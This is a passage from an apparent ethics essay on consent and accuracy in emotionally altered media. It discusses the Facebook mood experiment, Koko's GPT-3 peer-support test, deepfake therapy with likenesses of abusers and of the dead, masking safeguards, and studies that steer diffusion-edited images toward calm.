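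Facebook did not tell these people that they were in an experiment, and the article describes no attempt to tell them afterwards. The only requirement it gives for inclusion is that people viewed Facebook in English, so the sample may well have included teenagers and people with depression.

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given "informed consent for this research" by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. The American privacy group EPIC points out in *In re: Facebook* that the policy at the time did not mention research, testing or analysis. Facebook added those terms in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Vincent (2014), in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*, reports the company's reply that users had consented by accepting the policy, whether or not it used the word "research". Even with that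 word, the policy would not have told users that Facebook might try to change their mood.

Kramer and colleagues also defended the study by stressing that software had sorted the posts and no researcher had read them. That protects privacy, but people can object to having their mood altered even if nobody reads their posts. Kramer, who worked for Facebook, argued in a post reproduced by FutureFive that the omitted posts stayed visible on friends' own pages, but users had no reason to look for posts they didn't know were missing. He also argued that people wrote on average only one fewer emotional word per thousand. The team learned how small the effect was only by running the experiment, so its size can't justify having skipped consent. A small average effect also doesn't rule out a larger effect on a few people.

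In *Research at Facebook*, Schroepfer (2014), then the company's chief technology officer, wrote that Facebook ran the study to find out whether friends' positive posts made people feel bad, as earlier research had suggested. He conceded that the company should have considered non-experimental methods and had more senior people review the plan. He announced stricter internal review for research on deeply personal matters such as emotions.

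The study had also received little outside review. Hancock's employer, Cornell University, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because he had access only to the results, although the article credits all three authors with designing the research. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US federal rules on human research. He still called it a matter of concern that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

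Some ethicists defended the experiment. EPIC quotes a letter to *Nature* in which Michelle Meyer and 32 colleagues called it controversial but "not an egregious breach of either ethics or law". They argued that nobody benefits if companies may study users for profit but face punishment for publishing what they find. This is a good reason to encourage publication, but it doesn't show that consent was impossible. Facebook asked nobody, but it could have asked for volunteers, told them that it might alter their feeds sometime in the next few months, and explained the changes afterwards. This would have made the research harder, because volunteers might have watched for the changes and Facebook would have struggled to recruit enough of them to detect so small an effect.

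### Koko's use of GPT-3 in peer support

Koko is a nonprofit service on which people describe a problem and anonymous volunteers reply. For a few days in October 2022, it let volunteers ask GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft the reply, which they could send, edit or discard. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris disclosed the test on Twitter in January 2023 and said that about 4,000 people had received such replies, about 30,000 messages in total. *Discord's Kokobot triggers an ethics controversy* reports instead that Koko offered AI drafts for 30,000 posts and that volunteers accepted about half of them.

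Accounts also differ on what recipients knew. Edwards reports in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that the introduction to Koko's server promised "real people who truly get you". *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (NBC News, 2023) reports that each AI-assisted reply carried the notice "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", with no further explanation. Morris told Gizmodo (*A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*) that Koko had also explained the feature when people signed up.

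The notice was easy to misunderstand. A Koko bot already asked users about their problem and passed their posts to volunteers, so a recipient could reasonably have thought that the same bot had only delivered the reply. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reports that Morris also called the feature "opt-in", which seems to describe the volunteers, who could choose whether to use a draft. Recipients, whose feelings the messages were meant to change, could avoid the test only by not reading the reply.

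Morris defended the test by saying that a human had approved every message, recipients rated AI-assisted replies higher, and response times had halved. He also said that Koko always directed users at higher risk to crisis lines. In Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), he compared the drafts to the ready-made birthday greetings that social networks suggest. He argued that the test would be exempt from consent requirements because he did not plan to publish the results. That argument is ethically weak, whatever its legal merit, because publishing the results would not change what happened to the recipients.

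The Koko case can't settle whether emotional support stops working once people know its source, though people often cite it as proof that it does. Morris told NBC News that he had no official data to share, and his account changed. He first wrote that the replies stopped working when people found out that a machine had helped to compose them, but later told Gizmodo that by "people" he meant himself and his team. If the later account is right and the notice was clear, recipients preferred AI-assisted replies even though they knew about the AI, and disclosure did no visible harm. If the first is right, recipients learned about the AI only later, so the notice had failed to inform them.

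National Geographic reports that when Koko later gave users a choice about AI involvement, most opted out. Many of the 4,000 earlier users would probably have refused too.

### Does editing a feed put the user in control?

Gebhardt and colleagues argue that comparing emotional image editing with an untouched feed is misleading, because no such feed exists. Platforms already rank posts to hold attention, and creators use beauty filters to make pictures more appealing. Software that lets viewers turn down the emotional intensity therefore moves some control from platforms and creators to viewers. The researchers set four conditions: the user must start the editing, it must serve the user's own goals, the system must disclose it, and the user must be able to reverse it on demand. Without these, they write, the editing becomes "covert reality-shaping or censorship".

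The argument depends on those conditions, because the claim that feeds already manipulate people justifies very little by itself. Meyer reports that Susan Fiske, who edited the Facebook article for the journal, told *The Atlantic* that an ethics board had apparently approved the experiment because Facebook "manipulates people's News Feeds all the time". The psychologist Tal Yarkoni had defended the study with a similar argument, assuming that most users knew about the manipulation. He later admitted that he had been wrong and that a surprisingly large number had not known (Yarkoni, 2014, *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*). People have not consented to manipulation they don't know about, so it can't serve as the accepted standard for judging something new.

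The argument is much stronger under the four conditions. A woman who finds that her feed leaves her agitated, and who chooses to soften it, gains more say over her feelings. But the platform still decides which posts she sees, and the maker of the editor decides what "softer" means. Gebhardt and colleagues chose the target themselves, setting it at neutral valence and low arousal because earlier research linked that state to the weakest urge to keep browsing. Their software often reached it by making people look older or more fully dressed, and it sometimes altered their skin tone. Someone who asked for a calmer feed is unlikely to expect these changes, so the disclosure has to cover how the software changes pictures as well as the feeling it aims for.

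The disclosure should also describe the benefit accurately. In a test with 182 people, those who saw edited pictures spent no less time in the feed than those who saw the originals, and did not report feeling significantly different. The method takes 68.7 seconds per picture, so it can't yet run in real time.

### When someone else sets the target

Employers already have a product of this kind for sound. In February 2026, SoftBank (2026) launched SoftVoice to protect call-centre staff from abusive customers. It instantly makes a harsh caller's voice calmer but leaves the words unchanged, according to Asia News Network's *Japan's SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026). Government Technology's *How might an 'emotion-canceling' AI help call center workers* adds that workers can switch it on with one click.

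This tool could appear to meet all four conditions, since the worker starts it, probably wants less stress, knows what it does and can turn it off. Whether she is free to refuse it depends on what happens if she leaves it off. A manager could make the tool compulsory, or expect more calls per hour because each call is supposedly easier. She may also want to hear how frightened or angry a caller really is. An employer who wants genuine consent should keep individual choices out of performance records and keep addressing abusive calls in other ways.

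Schools have even more power over the people they want to help. Pupils can rarely leave a wellbeing programme, and a teacher who wants a quiet classroom may choose to calm a pupil who has good reason to be upset. But school involvement can also make a tool safer. For Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, researchers simulated crises in two apps that schools provide. In both cases, a real person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school. Pupils should know this can happen before they confide in the app, because some will be hiding their distress from their guardian or school.

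A parent who softens violent pictures in a ten-year-old's feed may well be doing the right thing, but the justification is the duty to protect a child. The argument about user control doesn't apply, because the child didn't choose the setting. The duty to protect also justifies less as children grow up. Shielding a child from pictures of a massacre is easier to defend than secretly making a fifteen-year-old's messages more cheerful after a breakup.

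When the platform sets the target, the user gains no control. Gebhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the same technique could raise arousal to keep people online. Even a platform that wanted to calm its users would fail the first condition if it turned the editing on by default and left them to work out how to turn it off.

### Minors and people in crisis

Researchers who work with children normally ask a parent for permission and the child for agreement, and treat the child's refusal as final. This is a sensible model for emotional software too, but a teenager who needs a parent's permission must reveal that something is wrong, and the parent may be part of the problem. One answer is to require parental permission for software that adapts to teenagers' moods or stores what they say, but let them reach human help without it.

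Systems need limits even when users are given better explanations. In *Feeling Machines*, Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) point out that even fully aware users can form deep attachments to AI systems, and they are particularly concerned about children, elderly people and people with mental health problems. For these groups, a developer should restrict what the system can do, for instance by capping how far it may alter a picture, even if it also gives them a clear notice.

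A distressed person's capacity to consent depends on what she is deciding. Someone who is crying can usually decide whether she wants to see a gentler picture now, but she is less able to decide whether a company may keep a recording of her voice for years, and that question can wait. The system should always respect a distressed person's refusal, and should treat her consent as covering only small, reversible steps.

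If someone may be in danger, the software should connect them with a person and stop trying to adjust their mood, since a user who feels briefly calmer may put off seeking help. The ethicist Alex John London told NBC News that he wanted to know how Koko had made sure participants "were not the most vulnerable users in acute psychological crisis". Referring people to crisis lines, as Morris said Koko did, only partly solves the problem, because it depends on recognising from a few lines of text who is in crisis.

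### Emotional data need their own consent

A request for comfort doesn't imply permission to collect information about the person's feelings. Ruth's app receives a recording of her voice, her account of the accident, the photograph and her rating. A company could use these to estimate when she is most upset and what soothes her, which an advertiser would also find useful. People may reveal a lot to such systems. One man said in KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* that chatbots gave him "someone that I could share more secrets with than my therapist".

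The app should therefore ask Ruth separately whether it may process her words to make the picture, infer her mood from her voice, store either kind of data, or use it to train a model. Only the first is necessary for the service she asked for. Ifländer and colleagues warn that emotion detection can make people police their own feelings over time, so even accurate detection that nobody misuses can do harm. If Ruth refuses emotion detection, the app has to ask her how she feels, which is slower but lets her decide what to say. Some laws also require companies to disclose emotion recognition.

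### A workable procedure and what it costs

A developer can address most of these difficulties with a five-step procedure. Researchers have hardly measured how much the steps reduce effectiveness, so the estimates here rely on indirect evidence.

1. **Choose the settings while calm.** Ruth would decide on an ordinary day which kinds of picture the app may alter, how strongly, and whether it may touch faces or injuries. When upset, she could lower these limits but not raise them. The cost is that she may misjudge what she will need. If she rules out changes to people, she also gives up the most powerful edits, since Gebhardt and colleagues note that people in a picture drive the strongest emotional responses. Someone who first opens the app in distress has no settings at all. The app could offer her spoken reappraisal alone, which would give up roughly half of the benefit, judging by the Pinzuti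 experiment.

2. **State the target feeling plainly.** For example, the app could tell her: "This will make the photo look gentler, to help you feel calmer. It will not show what happened." The cost is probably small for pictures based on a user's own words. Participants in the Pinzuti experiment knew what the pictures were for and still gave higher ratings, although demand effects may account for part of this. An effect that works only when people don't know about it would disappear, and a developer shouldn't count it as a benefit, because nobody can consent to it.

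3. **Mark altered content visibly.** The mark should be on the picture itself and describe the change, as in "AI edit: light, bruises and tubes changed". Koko's notice shows why a brand name is not enough. A mark may remind Ruth of the injuries she wanted to forget for a moment, and so reduce her relief. The developer should test the app with the mark in place, because that is the version people will use.

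4. **Allow a return to the original with one touch.** This lets Ruth check what the camera recorded, but it also exposes her to the distressing picture again. Some people will switch back and forth and lose the benefit. Participants in the feed study never saw the originals of the edited pictures, so it offers no guide to the size of this loss. Ruth could choose in advance to see a short warning before graphic originals. The button restores the picture but can't undo any change in how she feels or what she remembers.

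5. **Ask again when the model or the goal changes.** The company should also ask before it uses her data in a new way. Each request interrupts people, and Koko's experience suggests that many will decline when they have a real choice. If requests come too often, people will accept them without reading. A developer can limit them by letting the app adapt freely within the limits Ruth set, and asking only when it would go beyond them. Because gradual changes are hard to notice, the request should show her early settings and pictures beside recent ones. Until she answers, the app should keep the old version, which means that she misses any improvements and the company pays to run two models. If the old version is no longer available, the app should show her the original photograph.

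## Consent of the people shown in the images

Ruth can agree to let an app soften a photograph of her brother, but her consent covers only her own feelings and data. Her brother is a *depicted person*, someone whose likeness appears in a generated or edited image, whether or not they use the system. Most pictures that upset or console people show somebody else, so nearly every image system raises the problem of the depicted person's consent. The problem is most serious in deepfake therapy, where some patients want to confront a person who would almost certainly refuse to take part.

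### How a therapist speaks through another person's face

Hoek, Metselaar and colleagues (2024), in *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?*, describe a face-swapping method that lets the therapist control the likeness during a live video call. It has two parts. An *encoder* reduces a picture of a face to a list of numbers that describes its features, and a *decoder* turns such a list back into a picture. Engineers train one encoder on pictures of both the therapist and the depicted person, but they train the decoder only on the depicted person. During the call, the software treats every video frame in the same way:

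therapist's face → encoder → list of numbers → decoder → depicted person's face

The same encoder processes both faces, so it encodes a smile in much the same way on each. The decoder was trained to draw only one person, so when the therapist smiles, it draws that person smiling. The therapist sits in another room, and the patient hears the therapist's own voice.

Face swapping requires many pictures of the depicted person. Clinical work so far has used a simpler technique that animates a single photograph, so clinics have less of that person's data to collect and protect. Commercial services are moving toward techniques that use more of this data. Psychotherapy Networker's *Is Deepfake Therapy Out of Control?* (2025) describes software that copies the therapist's facial movements and can make the therapist's voice resemble the depicted person's.

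### Two women who confronted a likeness of their abuser

*Initial development of perpetrator confrontation using deepfake technology* (van Minnen, ter Heide and colleagues, 2022) describes the treatment of two women with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Jill, 36, had worked in a shop as a teenager, where her boss repeatedly assaulted her. Meg, 48, had suffered years of abuse by a group of older boys, who also forced her to abuse other children. Both women had completed an intensive eight-day trauma programme, after which they no longer met the criteria for PTSD. Six months later, both still blamed themselves, and Meg had relapsed.

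Each woman had one 90-minute session over Zoom. She had sent in a photograph of the perpetrator, and the software moved the mouth in time with the therapist's speech. The therapist answered with empathy rather than imitating the real man, following a manual of standard messages meant to reduce self-blame, such as "I am to blame, you are not to blame". The patient could consult a second psychologist, who was present, and could stop at any time. Jill trembled and avoided eye contact at first, then told the likeness that she saw him as the loser. Meg grew angrier as the therapist answered, and ended the session by slamming the laptop shut.

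Van Minnen and colleagues measured the first three items below a week before and a week after the session, and the others immediately before and after it.

| Measure | Jill | Meg | Approximate normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-blame | 4.50 → 2.00 | 3.20 → 1.20 | below 1.00 |
| Self-forgiveness | 23 → 29 | 23 → 32 | above 29 |
| PTSD symptoms | 11 → 4 | 47 → 16 | below 33 |
| Empowerment | 59 → 95 | 52 → 94 | above 65 |
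| Positive emotions | 27 → 41 | 33 → 40 | above 33 |
| Negative emotions | 21 → 8 | 27 → 18 | below 17 |

Every score improved, and both women said that the session felt more real than earlier exercises with photographs or imagined conversations. Even so, this is very early evidence, with no comparison treatment and only a week of follow-up. Jill's PTSD score was already far below the usual threshold, and her final score of 8 for negative emotions must be a mistake, because the scale starts at 10. Two of the six authors had co-founded 3DUniversum, the company behind the technology, but the article originally declared no conflict of interest. Van Minnen, ter Heide and colleagues (2023) corrected the declaration in *Corrigendum*.

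Van Minnen and colleagues obtained written consent from both women but do not mention asking or informing the two men whose likenesses they used. The likenesses made confessions that the real men may never have made. The one shown to Meg told her that he felt very bad about it every day, and nobody knows whether that is true of the real man. After her session, Jill went back without fear to the shop she had long avoided. This was a real gain, but the man she might have met there had not apologised. The team advises therapists to guide patients afterwards, especially those who plan to meet the perpetrator.

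### The trial that followed

*Deepfake perpetrator conversation for adults with sexual abuse-related posttraumatic stress disorder* (Ter Heide, Bicanic and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for a more careful test with ten patients. The researchers developed the treatment from a literature review and interviews with 15 experts and patient representatives. It takes half a day with two therapists and consists of a preparatory session, the conversation and a debriefing.

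The trial uses a *multiple-baseline design*, in which each patient serves as her own comparison. The team randomly assigns patients to wait 10, 15 or 20 days before the session. Patients rate themselves every day during the wait and for ten days after the session, which gives the 20 to 30 daily measurements in the protocol. They rate the negative thought, the feeling of guilt or shame, and the sense of weakness that trouble them most. If patients were recovering with time alone, their scores would improve gradually from the start. If scores stay level and then improve just after the session, however long the wait was, the session is the likelier cause.

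This design can show whether the half-day as a whole helps, but it can't isolate the effect of the likeness. Preparation, attention from two therapists and the chance to speak angrily might help just as much if an empty chair replaced the likeness. The team, which again includes one of 3DUniversum's founders, does not appear to have published any results yet.

According to the trial's entry in Onderzoek met Mensen, the Dutch register of medical research, the likeness will not apologise if the real perpetrator would be unlikely to do so, which is an important change from the pilot. This reduces the risk of false reassurance, although the therapist has to rely on the patient's account of what the man is like. The trial also admits only people who already have a frontal photograph of the perpetrator, so no one has to approach an abuser to get one. It excludes anyone who cannot fully understand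 that the image is fake.

### When the patient's interest might prevail

Hoek and colleagues begin with the therapist's duty to provide good care, meaning care that is safe, effective and suited to the patient's needs. The benefits of a treatment must outweigh its harms, and therapists should use it only when a less intrusive one would not be enough. They conclude that nobody has yet shown that deepfake therapy meets these conditions, so therapists should offer it only within research.

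They are particularly concerned about two risks. The first is overattachment, which they consider most likely in grief counselling. In a 2020 Dutch documentary, a widow about to meet a deepfake of her husband compared the meeting to a date and feared that one session would leave her wanting more. The second is that patients may lose track of what is real, at least emotionally. A bereaved person may find it harder to accept the death, and an abused person may come to trust a dangerous man. Patients may also start to associate the therapist with the person the therapist appears as in the deepfake.

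Therapists disagree about the danger of confronting a perpetrator's avatar. The trauma specialist Janina Fisher told Psychotherapy Networker that it was "the worst idea I've heard in my 44 years in the field", partly because many patients drop out of exposure treatments. Matthias Barker, who treats complex trauma, thought it might work much as flight simulators do for people who panic on planes.

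A recognisable deepfake of a living person is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR's exemption for personal and household use does not cover a professional therapist. Consent is one lawful basis for using personal data, but an organisation may also rely on a *legitimate interest* if it needs the data for that purpose and the depicted person's interests do not override it. Some countries also recognise portrait or personality rights, which mainly restrict commercial use of someone's likeness.

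Hoek and colleagues argue that the patient's interest in recovery can meet this test if the therapy is effective, a last resort and supervised by a therapist. The clinic must also store the files securely and locally, use specialised call software instead of Zoom or Teams, and make sure that a leaked video is recognisably fake. A watermark and the therapist's own voice both help people recognise the fake, so a service that disguises the voice removes one of these protections.

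### Testing the argument on three objectors

A perpetrator who finds out could object that the therapist used his face as a tool, made his likeness confess, and risked his reputation if the video leaked. A therapist cannot establish who committed a crime, and a patient may occasionally identify the wrong man, so the justification cannot be that the accused man forfeited any right to complain. It has to work even if he is innocent. The justification can hold if nobody outside the treatment sees the likeness and the clinic soon deletes it, because he then loses very little and the patient may gain a great deal.

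His better argument is that the therapist did not need his face. Psychotherapy Networker also describes AVATAR therapy, a treatment for people who hear voices, which researchers tested with 345 participants in a follow-up study. Its therapists speak through a computer-made face that represents the voice, so they don't need a photograph of a real person. Nobody has shown that a patient like Jill would do worse with such a face. The Dutch trial also required only eight sessions of trauma-focused treatment before entry, which is fairly few for a last resort.

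The GDPR gives people a right to object when an organisation relies on legitimate interest to use their data, and normally a right to be told about the use. There are exceptions to the right to be told, for instance where telling them would defeat the purpose or breach professional secrecy. A clinic may have good reason not to tell an abuser that it is using his image. But he can't object to something he doesn't know about, so the safeguards have to work without a complaint from him.

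A living relative has a stronger claim. Suppose a patient wants to rehearse a difficult conversation with her mother. Hoek and colleagues would waive consent where it is "impracticable", and they include perpetrators partly because perpetrators are unlikely to agree. But if an expected refusal were enough to waive consent, the requirement would not protect the people most likely to object. A better reason for not asking a perpetrator is that contact could endanger the patient. The mother poses no such danger, so the therapist should ask for her consent and accept a refusal, particularly since the patient can use ordinary role play instead.

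Some relatives can no longer give or refuse consent. Manevich and Haber (2026), in *Non-death loss and GenAI*, consider a hypothetical chatbot that imitates someone with dementia as they were before the illness. They would restrict its use unless that person had consented earlier or someone with valid authority could decide for them. A daughter might come to prefer the simulation to her living father, or treat its invented wishes as his when making decisions about his care. Hoek's argument mainly concerns the father's privacy, but he could also lose his daughter's company.

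A dead person who left no instructions has little legal protection, since the GDPR does not apply to the dead and national rules vary. Hoek and colleagues would respect a known objection. Without one, they would allow the therapy when it clearly benefits the patient, and they suggest discussing it with other relatives. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, whose proposal appears in *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025), would require consent given by the person while alive, or at least permission from the next of kin.

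If someone died before the technology existed, we can infer almost nothing from their silence about it. Permission from the next of kin is also imperfect, because the relative who gives it is often the one who wants the likeness. A sensible rule would be to ask at least one other close relative, and to allow only private, temporary use if the family disagrees. The argument for deepfake therapy is also weaker for grief than for trauma because, as Bak and Hoek acknowledge in *Is deepfake therapy ethically and legally acceptable?*, there is no evidence yet that it works for grief. Petkovski and colleagues have planned a nine-person trial, according to Behaviorist Book Club's *Virtual rescripting after loss using deepfake technology in prolonged grief treatment* (2026).

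### Commercial likenesses of the dead

Commercial products usually lack the therapist on whom Hoek's argument depends. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, examined the public pages of 93 systems, including 53 for remembering or imitating dead people. The rest dealt with pets, invented or living personas, and general tools for copying voices and faces. Information about consent or authority was limited for 82 of the 93, as was information about how to object. Information about deleting or exporting material was limited for 77. The audit did not test what happens inside the products, so some may have better controls than they advertise, but a relative without an account can see only the public pages.

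Company policies on consent differ. The Express Tribune (2025) reports that Eternos refuses to create avatars of people who can't consent, while ElevenLabs allows customers to make likenesses of loved ones after death. A strict company can't prevent people from recreating someone without consent, because they can ask a general chatbot to imitate that person. Of the 26 users in China whom Li and Lan (2026) interviewed for *Remember You*, 20 had used a general chatbot such as Doubao or DeepSeek.

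These users often found the conversations comforting. One woman felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and felt that the simulated grandmother forgave her. Some users also protected the dead person's privacy, for example by leaving out family secrets. But users tended to build an idealised version of the person, and one woman let her father's sternness fade because she did not want him "to become like that". All 26 had used such a system for at least a month, so the study does not include people who tried one and quickly gave up.

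In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), Manning, Sullivan and colleagues had 16 bereaved people each chat by text with two simulations of a dead relative or friend, for about 20 minutes per simulation. An operator passed messages to GPT-4 and checked its replies. Participants cared more about emotional tone than factual accuracy. One nearly stopped because his simulated stepfather called him "champ", a word the real man would never have used. All 16 said they would use such a system again, but almost all feared its effect on other grieving people, according to CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost*. These short, supervised sessions with volunteers do not show what happens when someone uses a likeness alone every night. But they suggest that a simulation can misrepresent a dead person and still satisfy the user, so user satisfaction is not evidence that the product is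 fair to the dead.

Manevich and Haber cite a study in which bereaved people with a stronger wish for a digital bond had more severe prolonged grief about five months later. People who are struggling most may want such a bond more, so this does not show that using a likeness causes harm. The grief researcher Lonneke Lenferink says in van Dam's *Rouwen met AI* that nobody yet knows for whom these tools work, and that anyone who uses one now is taking a risk.

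Sharing a likeness can also hurt people who never wanted to see it. The Irish Examiner's *Are 'AI Griefbots' the future of processing loss* reports that Zelda Williams pleaded with fans to stop sending her AI videos of her late father, Robin Williams. Consent to create a private likeness should therefore not count as consent to publish it or send it to the family.

### Private edits of friends and strangers

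Privately softening a photograph of a friend seems to do the friend little harm. People already imagine their friends differently, crop them out of pictures and draw on photographs. If the original and edited photographs never leave Ruth's phone, her brother loses very little, though she should still ask him once he is well enough. If a company receives the photograph, it gains data about his face and injuries. The GDPR's household exemption may cover Ruth, but not the company that provides the editing service.

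An edit's content matters even if nobody shares the image. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, based on interviews in Australia with 10 perpetrators and 15 victims, defines creating a sexualised image of someone without their consent as abuse in itself. Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* reports that none of the 10 perpetrators had faced legal consequences. A mood app that accepts any photograph and any request could easily be used to make such images, so its developer should block sexual or degrading edits of real people, even when a user says the picture makes him feel better.

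Users usually have no way to ask strangers for consent to alter their images. A viewer who softens a news photograph of an injured man may reasonably want to avoid distress, but the man may have wanted people to see what happened to him. An app that allows such edits should keep them temporary and private, and make the edited image hard to share as the original.

### Why masking protects people but weakens the effect

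One safeguard is a *mask*, a map of which parts of a picture the software may change. It has a value of 1 wherever there is a person and 0 everywhere else. For each pixel, the software calculates:

final picture = mask × original + (1 − mask) × edited

The software therefore keeps the original pixels wherever there is a person and uses the edited ones everywhere else. In Ruth's photograph, it could make the walls a warmer color and remove the equipment, but it could not change her brother's face, bruises or apparent age.

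But his face and bruises are what upset her. She reinterprets the picture aloud by saying that he is recovering, and the app can't illustrate this without changing how he looks. The same is true of most pictures of people, so masking removes much of the emotional effect along with the risk. Masking is likely to work better for a picture of a wrecked street, where the surroundings cause more of the distress.

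Masking also protects people only partly. An app could leave a man's face untouched but still misrepresent him by moving him from a hospital to a party. It may also still send his photograph to a server. A reasonable default would be to mask everyone in the picture, allow modest changes to overall light and colour, and allow edits to a person only with their permission. If Ruth wants a more hopeful scene before her brother can answer, the app could draw one with an invented figure.

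### What to ask about the photos and files

A reviewer should ask the developer or clinic to answer these questions with a record of where each file goes, because a general privacy promise is not detailed enough.

- Who took the source photograph, who appears in it, and could anyone safely ask them? A picture that is publicly available does not come with permission to animate it.
- Would fewer pictures, an invented face or no picture do the job? A therapist should be able to explain why the patient needs this particular likeness.
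- Does the patient or user have to contact someone dangerous, or search through distressing material, to provide the photograph?
- Where do the photograph, the generated video and any recording of the session go? The call provider may hold a copy even if the clinic stores everything locally.
- Can the company use the face, or what the user says to it, to train models or for any other purpose?
- Can the user download or share the result, and will a viewer who sees it out of context know that it is fake?
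- How can a depicted person or a relative object without opening an account, and does the company suspend the likeness while it looks into the complaint?
- What exactly does deletion remove, and when? Deleting the source photographs does not delete a decoder trained on them, which can still draw the person's face. The developer should delete the decoder, the generated clips and the backups as well.

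## Errors and bias in emotionally edited images

An emotionally edited picture can come out wrong even if everyone involved agreed to the edit. The software may give Ruth's brother a twisted hand, lighten his skin, or make him look worse than he did in hospital. Better software makes some of these faults rarer, but others follow from the aim itself, because a program that searches for a calmer picture will use whatever it has learned to associate with calm, including a person's age. Gebhardt and colleagues encountered both kinds of fault when they tried to make social media pictures less emotionally intense.

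### Steering a picture towards calm

The team aimed for neutral valence and low arousal to weaken the urge to keep browsing. They trained a neural network to predict both ratings from a picture, using 20,460 images that people had rated for ten research collections. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions differed from the human ratings by an average of 0.11 for valence and 0.12 for arousal. A second network, trained on the same ratings, makes its predictions while the diffusion model is still removing noise, so it can influence the final image.

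To edit a photograph, the software first works backwards to the noise from which the diffusion model would recreate it. It then removes that noise again, and at each step it calculates:

noise estimate = w × estimate with caption + (1 − w) × estimate without caption + s × emotion gradient

The caption describes the original picture. Setting w to 2 gives the caption a strong influence on the edited picture, which helps keep the scene recognisable. The gradient shows which small changes to the unfinished picture would bring its predicted ratings closer to the target. The setting s controls how strongly the gradient affects the picture, and the team fixed it at 0.2 in both of their studies with people.

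The target is a valence of 0.5 and an arousal of 0. The software measures an image's distance from the target by squaring the gap in each score and adding the results. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a man cheering on a clifftop a valence of 0.8 and an arousal of 0.6. The distance is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. An edit that lowers the arousal to 0.4 and leaves the valence alone reduces the distance to 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. The calculation doesn't restrict how the edit does this, so it could dull the sky, lengthen the man's sleeves or turn his hair grey.

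The team also built two simpler editors that use the same kind of prediction. One adjusts properties such as brightness, contrast and colour. The other changes the picture's style but keeps its content.

### What people felt when they saw the edits

In the first study, 56 people rated 12 photographs in five versions each. The average ratings were:

| Version | Valence (5 is neutral) | Arousal | Image quality |
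|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.43 | 4.39 | 3.43 |
| Black and white | 4.23 | 3.93 | 3.00 |
| Brightness and colour edit | 4.32 | 4.34 | 3.05 |
| Style edit | 4.23 | 4.33 | 3.00 |
| Diffusion edit | 5.23 | 4.00 | 3.27 |

Only the diffusion edit brought average valence close to neutral. It also lowered arousal, and its quality rating was not significantly lower than the original's. Gebhardt and colleagues therefore judged it the only method that worked.

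The valence result is weaker than it looks. The team chose six pleasant and six unpleasant photographs, leaving out any that were already close to the target. The originals averaged 4.43, not far from neutral, because the two kinds partly cancelled out. An average of 5.23 after editing therefore can't show that individual pictures became neutral. When the team repeated the analysis with the 12 pictures as the unit, the drop in arousal was significant but the change in valence no longer was. Twelve pictures is a small sample, but the result suggests that the method works much better on some photographs than on others.

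The second study tested whether calmer pictures change behaviour. The 182 people in the analysis browsed a feed of Instagram posts about fitness and travel, with the pictures unedited, in black and white, or edited by the diffusion method. After 30 seconds, they could press a button to switch permanently to a second feed of unedited pictures. Switching did not shorten the session, which always lasted five minutes.

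The results did not support the team's preregistered predictions. People stayed in the first feed for an average of 109 seconds with original pictures, 107 with black and white ones and 102 with edited ones, differences that could easily be due to chance. Reported valence did not differ either. The edited feed even scored slightly higher for arousal than the original one (4.54 against 4.23), though this could also be due to chance.

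Gebhardt and colleagues then looked only at the 171 people who had left the first feed before time ran out, and found that those with edited or black-and-white pictures left earlier than those with originals. The team labels this finding exploratory, and it depends heavily on excluding the 11 people who stayed to the end. Six of them had the edited feed and only one had the original. Leaving them out cuts the edited group's average time from 102 seconds to about 82, but the original group's only from 109 to 106. The team also collected the data for the edited feed about two weeks after most of the rest, so it did not fully randomise who saw which feed. These results do not support a claim that the software reduces browsing.

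Both studies also make the software look better than it is, because a person chose the pictures or settings first. For the feed, one of the researchers picked the best of eight attempts at each photograph, and for 47 of the 812 photographs, all eight had visible faults. An app that shows its first attempt would therefore have produced a faulty picture for at least 5.8% of these photographs, and probably more, since many of the others must have needed more than one try.

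### Why effect, quality and fidelity conflict

Gebhardt and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot maximize emotional effect, image quality and fidelity at the same time. The simpler editors preserved the content of each scene, but people barely felt the intended change and noticed that the pictures looked worse. Converting pictures to black and white also preserved their content and calmed people, with a similar loss of quality. The diffusion edit changed people's feelings without an obvious loss of quality, but it did so by changing what the pictures showed. It covered bare skin, altered facial expressions and made a small dog look less like a puppy. In one case it removed a woman from a deck by the water, although the caption mentioned her.

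The conflict between emotional effect and image quality is largely technical. Gradients from the emotion network sometimes clash with the caption and leave visible faults, and the team expects newer kinds of image model to be easier to steer. The conflict with fidelity is harder to remove. If a bruise upsets Ruth, an accurate picture of it will still upset her, however good the software becomes. A developer can choose how much accuracy to give up, but can't promise both a strong emotional effect and a faithful picture in such cases.

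Automatic scores are a poor guide to choosing an editing method. The emotion network predicted that the two simpler editors would shift feelings more than the diffusion method, but people reported the opposite. Standard computer measures also rated the simpler edits as high quality, but viewers did not. The team measured fidelity only by computer, and nobody in either study judged an edit side by side with its original.

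The risk grows when a developer uses the same network to make and grade pictures. *Make Me Happier* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes EmoEditor, which edits a photograph to evoke one of eight target emotions, such as contentment or fear. The team trained it on about 340,000 pairs of pictures. After each edit, a separate network predicts which emotion the picture will evoke, and the software tries again, up to 30 times, until the prediction matches the target with more than 80% confidence. The edit must also resemble the original, but not too closely, so the software rejects a very light edit even if that is all the user needs.

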